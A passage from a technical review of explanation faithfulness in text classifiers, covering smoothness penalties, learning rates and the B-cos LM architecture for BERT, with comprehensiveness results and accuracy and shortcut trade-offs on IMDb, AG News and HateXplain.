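These results suggest that a smoothness penalty mainly affects methods that depend on the function from input to output, most clearly gradients and integrated gradients. It probably also affects LIME and Kernel SHAP, although Mehrpanah and colleagues tested neither. Attention weights are intermediate values, so they can be unstable even when the output is smooth. Conversely, supervising the last layer's attention can change the attention while leaving the gradients mostly unchanged.

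A high learning rate may not work as well for text classifiers. The theory covers plain SGD and not adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which Xie and colleagues used for their language models. The image models were trained from scratch, whereas text classifiers usually start from a pre-trained encoder. Text also changes in whole words, so even replacing "superb" with "excellent" may be a large step in embedding space. Ghitu and colleagues came closer to a test on text when they penalised the largest gradient among word substitutions, but they measured accuracy and not the stability of the explanations.

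### Building the explanation into the network

Instead of rewarding a score, researchers can change the architecture so that the model's computation provides an explanation directly. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, do this with BERT and similar encoders. They remove all bias terms and replace each linear operation $w\cdot x+b$ with

$$\hat w\cdot x\;\big|\cos(x,\hat w)\big|^{B-1}$$

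where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. With $B=1.5$, the second factor is 0.95 if the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.32 if the cosine is 0.1. The unit therefore responds weakly to inputs that don't match its weights, which encourages training to align the weights with patterns that matter for the task.

Without biases, the whole network can be written as $W(x)\,x$, a weighted sum of the input embeddings whose weights depend on the text. A token's score is its term in this sum, and the scores add up exactly to the logit. Wang and colleagues convert a pre-trained model and fine-tune it for the task at the same time.

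The next table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for several attribution methods on ordinary BERT and on the converted model. AG News is a dataset of news articles sorted by topic.

| Attribution method | IMDb: ordinary | IMDb: B-cos | AG News: ordinary | AG News: B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 26.8 | 32.9 | 24.4 | 33.5 |
| Input x gradient | 18.3 | 61.7 | 15.3 | 26.9 |
| LIME | 51.5 | 70.1 | 45.0 | 58.0 |
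| Shapley value sampling | 58.3 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 15.9 |
| DecompX | 57.9 | – | 52.2 | – |
| Built-in B-cos scores | – | 75.3 | – | 64.2 |

The built-in scores are the most faithful. The new architecture makes LIME more faithful but Shapley value sampling much less faithful, although both methods work by masking words.

Differences in the models' confidence may also affect the comparison. On HateXplain, training the B-cos model with ordinary instead of binary cross-entropy lowered its comprehensiveness from 59.7 to 49.2, while accuracy stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a test without masking. They joined texts with different labels and measured how much of the positive score for each label fell on the right text. An uninformative method gets about 50 per cent. The B-cos model's built-in scores reached 77.6 per cent on HateXplain, compared with 67.2 for the best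 method on ordinary BERT, and 87.9 compared with 84.5 on AG News. On IMDb they were slightly lower, at 70.3 compared with 71.3.

Scores that add up exactly to the output can still leave out part of a word's influence, because the weights $W(x)$ depend on the whole text. In "not superb", "not" might reduce the weight on "superb". "Superb" would then get a low score, and "not" could get a score of zero even though it changed the prediction.

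The conversion lowered accuracy on IMDb from 94.1 to 89.9 per cent. With 20 more epochs of pre-training on Wikipedia before fine-tuning, accuracy was 91.8 per cent. A large $B$ can also strengthen shortcuts. Of the HateXplain test posts that contain the word "black", 49 per cent are labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53 per cent of them as toxic, the B-cos model with $B=1.5$ classified 57 per cent, and the one with $B=2.5$ classified 74 per cent. The unrounded percentages are consistent with a total of 102 posts, so the difference between ordinary BERT and $B=1.5$ is about four posts and could be chance. The difference between ordinary BERT and $B=2.5$ is about 21 posts, which is much less likely to be chance.
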